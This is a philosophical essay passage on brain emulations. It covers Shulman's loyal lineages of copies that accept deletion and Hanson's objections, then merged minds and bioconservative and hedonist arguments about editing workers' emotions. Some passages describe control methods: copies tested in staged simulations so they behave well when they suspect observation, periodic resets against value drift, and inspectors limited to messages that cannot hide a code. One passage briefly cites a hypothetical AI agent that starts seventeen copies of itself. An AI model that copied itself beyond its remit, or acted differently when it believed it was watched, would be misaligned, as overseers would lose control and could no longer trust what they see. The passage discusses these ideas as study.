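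Hanson tells Alexander that he offers no long-term assurances and that it is reasonable to worry about what will be lost. He claims that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era. That could be true even if owners later removed, one tweak at a time, every human trait that cost more to run than it earned.

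## Groups of copies made for total loyalty

A worker's wish to stay alive is one of the human traits that could cost an employer money. The contract lawyer may agree in the morning to make a copy that will end in the evening, but by then the copy may feel differently and might try to escape, or spend its last hour bargaining instead of checking contracts. Shulman's 2010 paper describes groups of related emulations that wouldn't do this, because each member will sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms and thinks they could easily come to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

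### How a loyal lineage could win

In this argument, an owner runs many copies of a single snapshot, tests them exhaustively and watches the emulation software as they respond to staged situations. For example, a copied lawyer might be offered a bribe that she thinks nobody will detect. Every copy begins with the same motives and loyalties, so tests on some copies are evidence about all of them, and one snapshot that passes can supply any number of trusted workers. Hanson adds in *The Age of Em* that emulations would agree to spend some time in simulations they couldn't tell from reality. A copy that met an unusual temptation at work would then suspect a test and behave well.

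The test results go out of date as the copies gain experience and their values change. In Shulman's solution, members would consent to being shut down after a limited time, before their values had drifted, and fresh copies of the same snapshot would replace them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon remarks that "Big Brother" could restart people from disk in this way to keep their goals as he wanted them.

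The group can also improve the snapshot by trial and error, testing different tweaks and kinds of education and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Some methods will work only on one person's brain. Shulman thinks superorganisms gain most from these, presumably because rival lineages can't borrow them.

These gains let the lineage outbid self-concerned workers for hardware, and loyalty helps it stay profitable afterwards. The faster contract lawyers in the earlier example lost their profit because lenders kept funding copies of them until the price fell. Members of a loyal group could limit how many copies they make, keep the price near $2 and spend the profit on a better template. Other developers would need patents and courts to limit copying in the same way, and Shulman expects them to face far more piracy than software companies do now, because emulated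 labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any program is today.

### Who would agree to be deleted

Some people may already be willing to make this sacrifice, for example because of their beliefs about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Someone who agrees might think that ending a copy and starting another from last night's snapshot is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Hanson expects most emulations to see short-lived copies this way, as parts of themselves that they choose not to remember.

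Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But he points out that the survey asked only about a person's successor. A member of a superorganism has to accept survival through a sibling instead, who split off earlier and remembers nothing of what the member has done since.

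Other people would regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman gives the example of a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts only by their results might agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more good. An owner could select such people without editing anyone.

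Training could strengthen these motives, and even a fairly selfish founder would have a reason to use it. Suppose an emulation, A, makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B cares only about itself, it will take $10 even when that costs C $20, and A will think the family worse off. Shulman concludes that A would want to train B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves.

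An owner could also edit the emulated brain directly. A tweak might weaken the fear of death, but devotion to one lineage depends on memories and beliefs, which nobody could write into a brain they don't understand. Early loyalty edits would therefore probably remove resistance to deletion, and owners would rely on selection and training to produce devotion. The edited worker might act like a soldier who gives up her life, but the soldier usually still wants to live, while the worker might lose nothing it values. Salamon warns that emulated brains can become "inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

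### War, tyranny and treaties

To show how differently a loyal population might behave, Shulman imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned people would think this a disaster, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

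Suppose the attacker has ten million members and one million survive. If the survivors can double their hardware every three weeks, they will be back to ten million in about ten weeks and will also hold whatever is left of the enemy's territory. That recovery is no comfort to a self-concerned person who expects to be among the nine million dead. A loyal member cares about whether the lineage and its aims continue, and a single saved file is enough to restart the lineage. Fear of retaliation would therefore deter a population of self-concerned people but might not deter a population of loyal copies.

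The example assumes the attacker's snapshots and chip factories survive. Hanson says emulations need not fear death but would fear war's destruction, and a group that lost its factories would take much longer to recover. Self-concerned emulations could also keep backups in a safe place. If they saw restoration from a backup as survival, they would have much less to fear from retaliation. An unusual view of identity could therefore make a population dangerous even if its members weren't especially loyal.

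At home, a superorganism could staff an army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of one saved state and replace them before they changed their minds. It could have one official watching every other resident. Shulman thinks that a government like this could ban dangerous weapons or enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but it could also create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators eventually die, and until then their officers might turn against them. A dictator who could reset the officers every day would reduce that risk. However, any flaw that the tests missed would be present in every copy.

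The same methods could help hostile states keep a treaty. In Shulman's scheme, each side contributes copies from its own lineage to joint teams of inspectors, who live inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every inspector has a separate way to raise the alarm, but can send only short, public messages that can't hide a code. The program regularly resets the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget any secrets they have seen. A country could then let them in without giving its rivals information for an attack.

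Enough treaties of this kind could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton. Shulman sees a strong reason to want one, because it could forbid alterations that raise output but also raise the risk of insanity or changed values. Without a singleton, competitors may have to adopt them. He worries that before one forms, this competition might leave a population with "quite inhuman values". He suggests choosing, testing and training the first emulations carefully, so that whichever groups take over start with benevolent values.

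### Hanson's reply

Hanson responds in the Overcoming Bias post where he argues that a copy can accept the terms of its life before it exists. He first objects that larger systems share values less fully. The parts of one brain share them more fully than the members of a family do, and a team shares them more fully than a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values drift apart as they do. Finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of resources, and people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger units than humans do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers a whole civilisation.

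The organisms and nations behind this pattern could not reset their members to an earlier state. In a LessWrong discussion, *How might a co-operative explosion happen?*, one participant thinks that copying and resetting minds would be "a major breakthrough" in value sharing, while Hanson expects only an incremental improvement. Another points out that human values are partly about oneself. Two copies of a selfish man have the same values, but they still disagree if each wants the best room in the house for himself. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also allows that emulations might cooperate no better than humans do now. A lineage would therefore need members who are exact copies and who also care about each other, as Shulman proposes.

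Hanson's second objection is that a lineage relying on brief copies of one mind will innovate less. Copies that work at different jobs learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to combine in one mind. A lineage that always returns to a single template has to use whichever copy is best on average, and that copy may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's group could save a new snapshot after each period of training, but a lineage with fifty specialist templates would have fifty sets of loyalties to test. Hanson accepts a limited version of the idea in a note added to the Overcoming Bias post. He expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and he expects these copies to work together a little more easily than strangers would.

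He also suspects that greater loyalty would involve a trade-off. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to loyal teams, so moving them closer to a "borg" ideal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. He does not measure this loss. Evolution also acted on people who had no copies, so those who died for their team usually lost all chance of having more children. Selection therefore did little to test how loyal a mind could become if its death meant only that its lineage lost an afternoon's memories. The trade-off may exist, but the history of human teams is weak evidence of how large it would be.

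The fourth objection, about contracts and property, is harder to answer. Farmers with property rights have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers often replaced them, without anyone having to be devoted to a group. Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from other lineages, who might steal or enslave them. Hanson argues that once courts and police exist for that purpose, applying the same rules among copies of one person takes little extra effort, probably much less than keeping all their values identical.

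This covers most ordinary work. A firm that controls the hardware can end a copy of the lawyer at the agreed time whether or not she is devoted to the firm. Contracts work less well for people whose job is to enforce them, such as police officers and treaty inspectors, and for agreements between countries that have no court above them. Shulman's argument is strongest in these cases, so loyal copies might hold much of the power even if they are a minority of workers.

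In his later book, Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust families or identical twins. Clans would borrow money, bargain over wages and accept legal liability together. But he expects work teams to need members who think in different ways, and most emulations to identify mainly with their job and associates. He thinks clan nepotism would be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, so employers and cities would try hard to suppress it. If he is right, employers would have good reason to avoid workers who were loyal first to their own copies.

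### Whether to judge the member or the group

If loyal groups did dominate, the question of whether they were human could apply to each copy or to the whole lineage. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010) compares superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body, which suggests considering the group as a whole. A comparison to soldiers or monks suggests considering each member instead.

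*How might a co-operative explosion happen?* discusses a passage by Glenn Gray about soldiers in battle, who feel "I" turn into "we" and find self-sacrifice easy because their comrades will live on. People still consider these soldiers human. But the feeling normally fades after the battle, and the soldier returns to his own plans. An emulation's owner could take a snapshot of it at the height of this feeling, start every copy in that state, and end each one before the feeling wore off.

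Monastic orders keep up their devotion for much longer. Monks give up property and marriage, promise obedience, and belong to an order that will outlive them. They join as adults after a trial period, and some leave. A monk can come to doubt the order years later, whereas a loyal copy ends before it has time to. Each copy might have an ordinary human mind but no chance to change its views, because the group runs it so briefly.

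Most worker ants don't reproduce, so evolution shapes them mainly through the success of their colony. Similarly, a copy's qualities would last in a loyal lineage only if they reached the next template, and the group would choose templates that were useful to it. Its members could start out recognisably human, with humour and private tastes, and lose these over many generations because nothing in the process protected them. Companies today have less power over their staff. One participant in the same discussion observes that an employee can leave a failing firm, but a cell's parts die with the cell. Emulations that run on their employer's hardware would be more like the cell's parts.

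Writers on AI systems face a similar problem in counting minds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself, and asks whether there are now seventeen agents or one. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but notes that copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also discusses coherent desires as a criterion, along with consciousness and concern for one's own welfare. A superorganism looks much like a single agent by the criterion of coherent desires. If each copy has its own experiences, the consciousness criterion gives as many minds as there are copies. The welfare criterion is difficult to apply to a copy that no longer cares what happens to it.

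When deciding what is human, it makes more sense to judge each copy than the whole group, as long as their minds remain separate. A copy in pain feels it alone, even if all its siblings share its aims. But counting each copy separately is a poor way to allocate political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that one vote for each AI instance would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Under that rule, a loyal lineage could win an election by making more copies of itself shortly before the vote.

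### When the minds are joined

Members of a superorganism have the same aims but separate thoughts. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers joining the minds themselves. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and if surgeons cut it, each half develops its own knowledge and preferences. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, connecting the brains of two people, Albert and Bob. Once a computer is emulating both brains, linking a neuron in Albert's to one in Bob's may be no different in principle from adding a link within Albert's. The two brains would then have to learn what each other's signals meant, which might take months or years.

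Merging minds could solve some of the problems that copying leaves. Two minds that merge can be sure of each other's commitment, and neither can leave the hard work to the other. Specialists could also pool what they had learned, which would answer Hanson's objection about innovation. However, Sotala and Valpola think directly connected brains would probably have only one focus of conscious attention. An employer who merged two lawyers might then pay for twice the hardware but have only one contract checked at a time. Sotala and Valpola suggest an artificial extension of the brain that could support several streams of thought at once, but nobody has built one.

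Merging is also risky because the minds may turn out to be incompatible or hostile. Two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. Many people would refuse to merge because they want to keep their secrets or their identity, but Sotala and Valpola doubt that this reluctance would last under competition. If merging made workers even slightly more productive, minds that don't care about staying separate could soon outnumber the rest. In the extreme case, so many minds would share the same memories that it would no longer make sense to talk about individuals.

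Philosophers would disagree about whether Albert and Bob survive the merging of their minds. On some views the merged mind, which Sotala and Valpola call "Albob", is both of them. On others it is a new person and the two originals no longer exist, so forcing someone to merge might amount to murder. After a complete merger there would be no separate member left to judge, only Albob, who comes from two humans and remembers growing up as each of them.

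## Bioconservative arguments that human nature limits editing

Bostrom and Shulman want to restrain editing because of what competition could do to a whole population. Bioconservatives would restrain it even without competition, because they think human nature should limit how far people are altered. They developed their arguments about drugs and genetic changes. *Human Enhancement*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "enhancement" in this debate normally covers only biomedical changes, so the arguments have to be extended to apply to emulations. Some count only against particular edits, while others count even against an unedited upload, because it has no living body, was never born and doesn't need to age.

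### Emotions as part of human dignity

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wants society to steer biotechnology towards healing people and away from redesigning them. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on "Factor X", which is what all people share once their accidental differences are set aside. A review in The Christian Century lists its parts as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thinks none of these is enough alone, and that people deserve respect for the combination. Early in the book, he responds to the objection that human emotions are an accident of evolution, so nobody need feel bound to keep them. He argues that this shared nature, accidental or not, shapes people's basic values and the kinds of government they can live under. Altering the emotions may therefore change what people want from one another and which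 rights they will grant.

Fukuyama's argument counts against removing grief or boredom, because either edit narrows the range of emotions. It also counts against total loyalty, since a worker who can put nothing above her lineage has lost much of her capacity for moral choice. Making her want her job is suspect too, because people's aims grow out of what they feel. Sleep is not among the traits he lists, so a contract lawyer who never slept could keep her Factor X. An unedited upload that really thinks and feels as its original did could also have it, but Fukuyama might exclude uploads because he attributes dignity to members of the human species.

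Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies by separating two meanings of "dignity". It can mean moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence of character, which people have to very different degrees. Fukuyama seems to fear that if new kinds of people gain moral status, some existing people will lose theirs. Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else, and he thinks they could extend it again, to "flesh or silicon". The precedent isn't exact, because those groups had the relevant capacities all along and prejudice kept them out, whereas an edited worker might lack some. But societies also give full status to people with severe mental disabilities, so a worker who lacks an emotion need not lose her rights.

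Dignity as excellence is less helpful to an employer. In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom treats it as a quality that comes in degrees and that beings other than humans can have, so an edit can lower it. Bioconservatives often cite Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers breed and condition their subjects to be content. Bostrom answers that these rulers deliberately stunt their subjects rather than enhance them, and that the best protection is to let individuals decide about their own bodies and minds. His defence of enhancement therefore doesn't cover an owner who takes away the lawyer's boredom, her grief and her wish to do anything else, since that owner is acting much like Huxley's rulers.

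### Ageing bodies and unearned changes

The bioethicist Leon Kass, then chair of the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues in his essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* that each species has its own nature (Kass, 2003). In his view, turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and turning him into something more than a man might do so too. Kass accepts that some natural things, such as cancer and smallpox, are bad. He would therefore protect only the parts of human nature that are good, and he tries to identify them.

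Kass also argues that it matters how a change comes about. Someone who keeps facing what frightens her can understand how this makes her braver, and the courage is her own doing. A drug acts on her while she plays no part, and Kass says that a drug which removes fear does not produce courage. This applies closely to Shulman's loyal copies if an owner makes them by weakening their fear of death, because they would accept deletion calmly without having overcome anything. Kass also imagines "erotogenin", a drug that perfectly mimics falling in love, and says it would matter to him if a woman loved him only because she had taken it. A lawyer who loves contracts because of an edit is in a similar position. Whether she chose the edit makes little difference to Kass, because choosing to take a drug doesn't make its effects her own doing.

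His other argument is about what people need to live well. He thinks they must feel that something is missing before they can aspire to anything, which counts against abolishing boredom. He also thinks that someone who cannot grieve has not loved. Sleep is again the mildest case. Kass allows that drugs that prevent drowsiness may help people study or paint with their own powers, and says that if he learned more by taking them, he would still be the one learning. But he is thinking of occasional help rather than a life without sleep.

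Unlike Fukuyama's argument, this one counts against even unedited uploads. Kass describes a good life as having a time to grow up, a time to flourish and raise the next generation, and a time to look back, with a body that shows its age. In his view, physical decline also helps people accept death. An upload scanned at 40 could stay 40 for centuries. A task copy does have an end, but two hours of checking contracts includes none of the stages of life that Kass values. Anyone who accepts emulations as human has therefore rejected this part of his case, and can use only the rest against particular edits.

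Buchanan, in *Human nature and enhancement*, argues that human nature cannot serve as the standard. It contains both good and bad characteristics, and he sees no reason to believe that removing some of the bad ones would endanger the good ones so much that nobody should try. He adds that people already judge human nature by a separate idea of what is good, so they could still judge if that nature changed. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?*, name the two ideas behind this kind of reply. The "mixed bag" idea is that some of our nature is good for us and some is bad. The "inert" view is that a trait's being natural is not, by itself, a reason to keep or change it. Bostrom puts the first idea more bluntly, listing murder, torture and racism among the products of human nature.

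Kass accepts that human nature mixes good and bad traits, so he and Buchanan disagree mainly about whether the good traits can survive without the painful ones. Buchanan doubts that they are so closely tied, but Kass thinks some are, such as love and grief. They could settle this only one trait at a time, and calling a trait "natural" would not help much. An owner of emulations could test many edited copies, but an owner who measures only how many contracts the copies check won't notice if they no longer love anyone.

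### Values that belong to a species

In *Humanity's end* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar objects only to radical enhancement. He defines this in a summary of the book, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), as adjusting human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. He had earlier defended a liberal view of some genetic enhancement, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). His argument depends on the idea that different species can have different values. It could be a mistake for a human to exchange her life for a posthuman's, even if the posthuman's life is good by posthuman standards, because she would lose experiences that matter to her as a human.

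Agar's definition covers a worker who never needs sleep. It also seems to cover an unedited brain running at a thousand times human speed, though no writer on emulation counts a speedup as an edit. The other four test edits fit the definition badly because they mostly remove something rather than raise an ability. But Agar's reason for objecting applies to them at least as well, since a lawyer who can no longer mourn, or who cares only about her lineage, is probably further from human values than one with an extraordinary memory.

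Agar also spends a chapter arguing that uploading is a bad bet. The upload might not be conscious, in which case the person has died and gained nothing. By the time the technology exists, medicine may also offer safer ways to live longer. These are reasons for a living person to refuse the scan, but they don't help decide how to treat a conscious emulation that already exists.

The argument is weakest in moving from being human to having a reason to stay human. People often change their values, and are sometimes glad they did. Agar's relativism is also awkward when applied to edited workers. If an owner makes a mind that values only contracts, its life may be good by its own standards, and Agar can object only to the change that produced it.

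### Halving the capacity for boredom

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Their evidence includes a survey of California electricity customers. Sixty per cent of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep it at the price they paid, and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58 per cent preferred their own service and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the reliable one.

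Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by taking a change that somebody thinks would be harmful and asking about the opposite change. If that would be harmful too, the critic has to explain why the present level is better than those just above and below it. Most levels on a scale are not, so it would be a coincidence if people were already at one that is.

Suppose an engineer can halve the contract lawyer's capacity for boredom, so that she grows restless after four hours of similar contracts instead of two. Hardly anyone would think her life would be better if she grew restless after one hour, so a critic who says the edit would make her life worse has to explain what is special about two hours.

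Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to answer.

- **Evolution may have set the level correctly.** They accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body. But boredom evolved among foragers, and evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make anyone's life go well.
- **Changing may cost more than it gains.** The costs of adjusting come once and the benefits last. An emulation's owner could also save a snapshot first.
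- **Something unexpected may go wrong.** Something unexpected may also go right, so uncertainty favours the present level only if the likely harms are larger.
- **The change may replace her with someone else.** A very large change might, but a somewhat more patient lawyer is surely the same lawyer.

The best answer I can construct for the critic starts from the heart.

Boredom works together with curiosity, ambition and the ability to concentrate. It lets the lawyer notice that she is learning nothing from what she does, and it may be the only thing that would make her ask for different work. If its strength fits her other traits, making it stronger or weaker without changing them could do harm, as a heart too large or too small for her body would.

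The fit can't be very exact, because people differ in how easily they get bored and many patient people live well. Halving the capacity therefore probably survives the test, but the case for abolishing it is less clear. Bostrom and Ord say in a note that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. A critic of abolition only has to believe that the best level is somewhere above no boredom at all, not that two hours is ideal. This limits the test's usefulness for the five edits, most of which remove a trait or push it to an extreme. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for critics to meet its burden of proof.

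Bostrom and Ord illustrate a second version with a poisoned water supply. The poison slightly damages everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy makes up the loss. Years later the poison clears, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Nobody would add more poison to prevent that, and they infer that the therapy would have been worth having from the start. In the lawyer's case, a software fault might make emulations bored after one hour instead of two, until engineers install the halving edit to bring them back to two. When someone repairs the fault, the edit will take them to four. But an engineer could restore the old level by removing the edit, without damaging anyone's brain. Some emulations might sensibly ask for that, so the second version is less decisive for boredom than for intelligence.

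Reducing the need for sleep, which Bostrom and Ord mention as another use of the test, is easier to defend. Few people would want to need ten hours a night, and it is hard to see why eight should be ideal.

### Deciding what someone else will be like

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) is concerned more with the attitude of the person who changes a trait than with which trait changes. He objects to a drive to master human nature, which he thinks destroys people's appreciation of their talents as gifts that are not wholly their own doing. Parents, he writes, should accept children as they come, not as "instruments of our ambition".

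An employer who edits workers for profit clearly makes them instruments of ambition, so Sandel's argument counts against all five edits, including the one that eliminates sleep. An owner can show the same attitude without editing, as in Shulman's example of one who tests a snapshot exhaustively and then starts every worker from it, leaving as little as possible to chance. The argument applies less obviously to a single unedited upload, which has whatever gifts and faults its original happened to have.

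Kass shares Sandel's unease but objects that gratitude for what is given is no guide to which gifts to accept, because malaria is given too. Bostrom and Ord are kinder to Sandel than to most critics, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children and so may pass the reversal test. Someone who opposes giving employers more control over their workers' characters could pass it in the same way, by wanting employers to have less control than they do now. Yet Sandel's best example is the unconditional love of parents, and he accepts that people choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities. Employers also choose staff for their qualities and owe them no such love, so the case against an employer needs a reason that applies between strangers.

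In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues against choosing children's genes. He considers a teenager who learns that her parents selected hers to give her, say, a talent for mathematics. A child can argue with ambitious parents and, as an adult, reject what they wanted, but she cannot argue with a gene. Her parents have fixed part of her character for their own reasons, without her consent, and she may no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life. Her relationship with them is also permanently unequal, because a product cannot design its designer. Habermas makes an exception for preventing severe illness, since a doctor can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree.

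Habermas does not think that nature is sacred. He says that his argument would no longer apply if the teenager could painlessly undo the change or had chosen it herself, and that the case would then be much like cosmetic surgery. His argument therefore does not apply to a volunteer's unedited upload, and it might not apply to any of the five edits if an emulation freely chose it for itself. Habermas also says that a clone, modelled on an earlier twin, loses an open future. This comparison fits emulations only loosely, because a copied lawyer remembers the earlier life as her own. Her owner may still know from thousands of other copies what she is likely to do next.

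Habermas's argument applies most directly to edits that an employer imposes. Parents usually want their child to flourish, even if they are wrong about how. An employer who makes the lawyer want to check contracts, or makes her loyal enough to accept deletion, fixes her character for the employer's ends and ties her to one way of life. If she had thought of giving up law to teach before the edit, the employer could have tried to talk her out of it, and she could have argued back. After the edit, she no longer wants to teach, so she has no reason to argue. Removing sleep, boredom or grief doesn't commit her to a particular job, but the employer still cannot assume her consent, because none of these is a disease. Habermas doubts that even a better memory is always a benefit, since being unable to forget can be a curse.

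Several philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, asked Habermas why it should matter whether a person's traits come from chance or from a designer. He answers that nobody is responsible for chance, whereas a designer has made a decision that belonged to someone else. Bostrom replies that a teenager with designed genes has as much choice as if chance had picked them, and perhaps more, because health and intelligence make more kinds of life possible than they rule out. He recalls predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of it, which proved entirely false. He answers a related worry from the philosopher Hans Jonas by saying that later generations will have the technology to undo what their ancestors did.

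These replies defend parents well, but they are weaker as a defense of employers. An employer gains by closing off other lives the lawyer might want. A tweak may be easier to undo than a genetic change, but the lawyer can't undo it without the help of the owner, who controls the hardware and the snapshots.

A more serious difficulty is that the edit may leave the person with no objection to it. Habermas's teenager is harmed because her own plans conflict with her parents' design, but a lawyer whose employer has edited her to love contracts feels no conflict. Habermas considers a similar case, in which a programme shapes someone's whole identity and leaves no earlier self that could object. He holds that other people could still criticise the designer, and that the moral reason for objecting is the same when the person affected cannot voice it. An employer therefore couldn't defend the edit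 by pointing out that the lawyer never complains. But the lawyer, if asked, would not want critics to object on her behalf.

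## Engineering away suffering and grief

Some people would edit minds out of kindness rather than for profit. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in people and animals, and he includes grief in that suffering. An employer who removed the contract lawyer's grief to save working time could therefore claim to have helped her.

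### Replacing pain with smaller pleasures

In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on his website HedWeb, Pearce argues that better living conditions alone will never end suffering. Twin studies suggest that each person's mood fluctuates around a partly inherited level and tends to return to it after good or bad events. He therefore wants to raise that level, mainly by changing genes.

Pearce rejects the wireheading that Alexander expected employers to use, because constant reward makes a person feel equally good whatever happens, so her feelings no longer help her decide what to do. He would keep the differences between feelings and move the whole scale upwards. Suppose the lawyer's mood is −5 when she misses a faulty clause, 0 on an ordinary day and 5 when a client thanks her. Wireheading might hold it at 25 all the time. Pearce's method might add 20 to each figure, giving 15, 20 and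 25. She would never feel bad, but she would still have a reason to look for faulty clauses. The EA Forum's entry *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss".

Pearce takes hyperthymic people as his model, a very small minority who are nearly always happy yet respond sensibly to events. He describes them as energetic and productive, traits that would also suit an employer. He thinks that if people's whole range of moods were raised, they could keep states that do the same job as pain, anxiety and guilt without feeling unpleasant.

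It is less clear that a smaller pleasure can do everything that pain does. Pearce points out that severe pain takes priority over everything else in a person's life. He means this as a reason to abolish it, but the same urgency makes pain a good protection. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away at once, but she might react more slowly if the stove only took her from bliss to contentment. Pearce answers that an intelligent response depends on noticing differences, wherever they fall on the scale. That may be enough for choosing between two contracts, but a warning of injury also has to interrupt whatever the person is doing. Hyperthymic people don't settle the matter, because presumably they still feel pain when they burn themselves.

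An emulation avoids much of this difficulty because it has no tissue to injure. Its owner could stop physical pain without editing the brain, by leaving pain out of the signals the virtual body sends. Psychological pain is harder to remove because it arises within the emulated brain, and some of it would still be useful. Fear might keep the lawyer from signing a ruinous agreement, and guilt might keep her from betraying a colleague. But her owner could raise her mood gradually and restore an earlier snapshot if her judgement suffered.

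Pearce would not recommend this route. He is sceptical about uploading and doubts that conventional computers can be conscious in any interesting way, and if he is right, an emulation has no suffering to abolish.

### People who feel little pain or fear

The closest documented human example is Jo Cameron, whose case Habib, Okorokov and colleagues described in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). Doctors in Inverness, Scotland, noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. After a hip replacement the year before, she had never rated her pain above one out of ten. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing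 memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence.

Cameron has two genetic changes that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters from the neighbouring gene FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four unrelated people, and roughly three times as much of two similar substances. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain. In a follow-up study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells. Cells with one edited copy made about half the usual amount of the RNA used to make the enzyme.

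If such a small chemical change can have such a large effect, similar changes might work on an emulation. But Cameron is one person, and nobody has reproduced her condition with a drug. Mikaeili and colleagues note that none of the many drugs that block FAAH has reached the clinic. One caused a fatal brain illness in a trial, and researchers later traced the illness to the drug's effects on other parts of the body's chemistry. The gene is also active in nerve cells outside the brain, so an emulation of the brain alone might not reproduce everything that happens in Cameron.

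Cameron's medical history shows why bodies need pain. Arthritis had badly damaged her hip and thumb without hurting her. People born with no sense of pain can fare much worse. As children, they bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Nesse (2005), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, says that almost all of them die by early adulthood, but he relies on a review from 1963. Cameron's case shows that someone with a milder form can live a long life.

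An emulation without a vulnerable body would face none of these injuries, so whether a mind can do without fear and low mood matters more to its owner. Nesse thinks that people without anxiety may take unjustified risks, and that people who cannot feel low may keep pursuing goals they will never reach. Cameron nonetheless seems to live well. She is married with two children, and her doctors found her talkative and optimistic. The case report does not describe how she reacted to a death, such as her father's, so it is not evidence that someone can love people without grieving for them.

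### How long bereaved people grieve

The psychologist George Bonanno found that many bereaved people, and in some studies most, grieve only briefly and soon function as well as before. *Love and Death* (Moller 2007) draws on his work and other studies. In one, nearly half of the participants did not have even mild depression after losing a spouse. Another compared bereaved older people with a control group over 30 months and found a significant effect on depression only at two months. About 10 per cent of bereaved people feel much better after the death than before it. In studies that began before the death, many of the most unhappy survivors were already unhappy then. But some people never recover, and the risk of dying rises sharply soon after a spouse's death.

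People who recover quickly from a loss may still have grieved. Nesse hoped to find people who never grieve in the Changing Lives of Older Couples study, which had interviewed people before their spouses died. Six months after the death, 17 per cent said they had never felt intense pain or grief. Only six of 250 said they had never grieved, felt lonely or missed their spouse, and four of those six reported "painful waves of missing" in answer to another question, leaving two people with no sign of grief.

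Widowed people who reported little grief had marriages much like everyone else's and were not unusually isolated. This only partly counts against Kass's claim that someone who cannot grieve has not loved, because so few of them felt nothing at all. It also suggests that an employer could get workers who recover quickly by choosing whom to copy, but would probably have to edit an emulation to get one who never grieved.

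### What grief might be good for

Moller grants that people who recover quickly can still have cared about their partners, since they made sacrifices for them and were pained by their smallest misfortunes. But he sees other reasons to regret a quick recovery. A baseball player who believes he is vital to his team is wrong if the team does just as well after he leaves. Likewise, if a wife recovers quickly from her husband's death, he may have mattered less to her than they both thought. Moller also thinks that emotions help people perceive value, so a widow who no longer feels her loss cannot fully take in what she has lost. He allows that recovering quickly may still be best overall.

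Aaron Smuts argues in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* that resilience after a death dismays people because it means the survivor will stop caring about the person who died. He objects to making the problem sound too much like a gap in knowledge. *Love, Death, Grief* (Schönherr, 2019) rejects another version of the complaint, that most people grieve less than their loss warrants.

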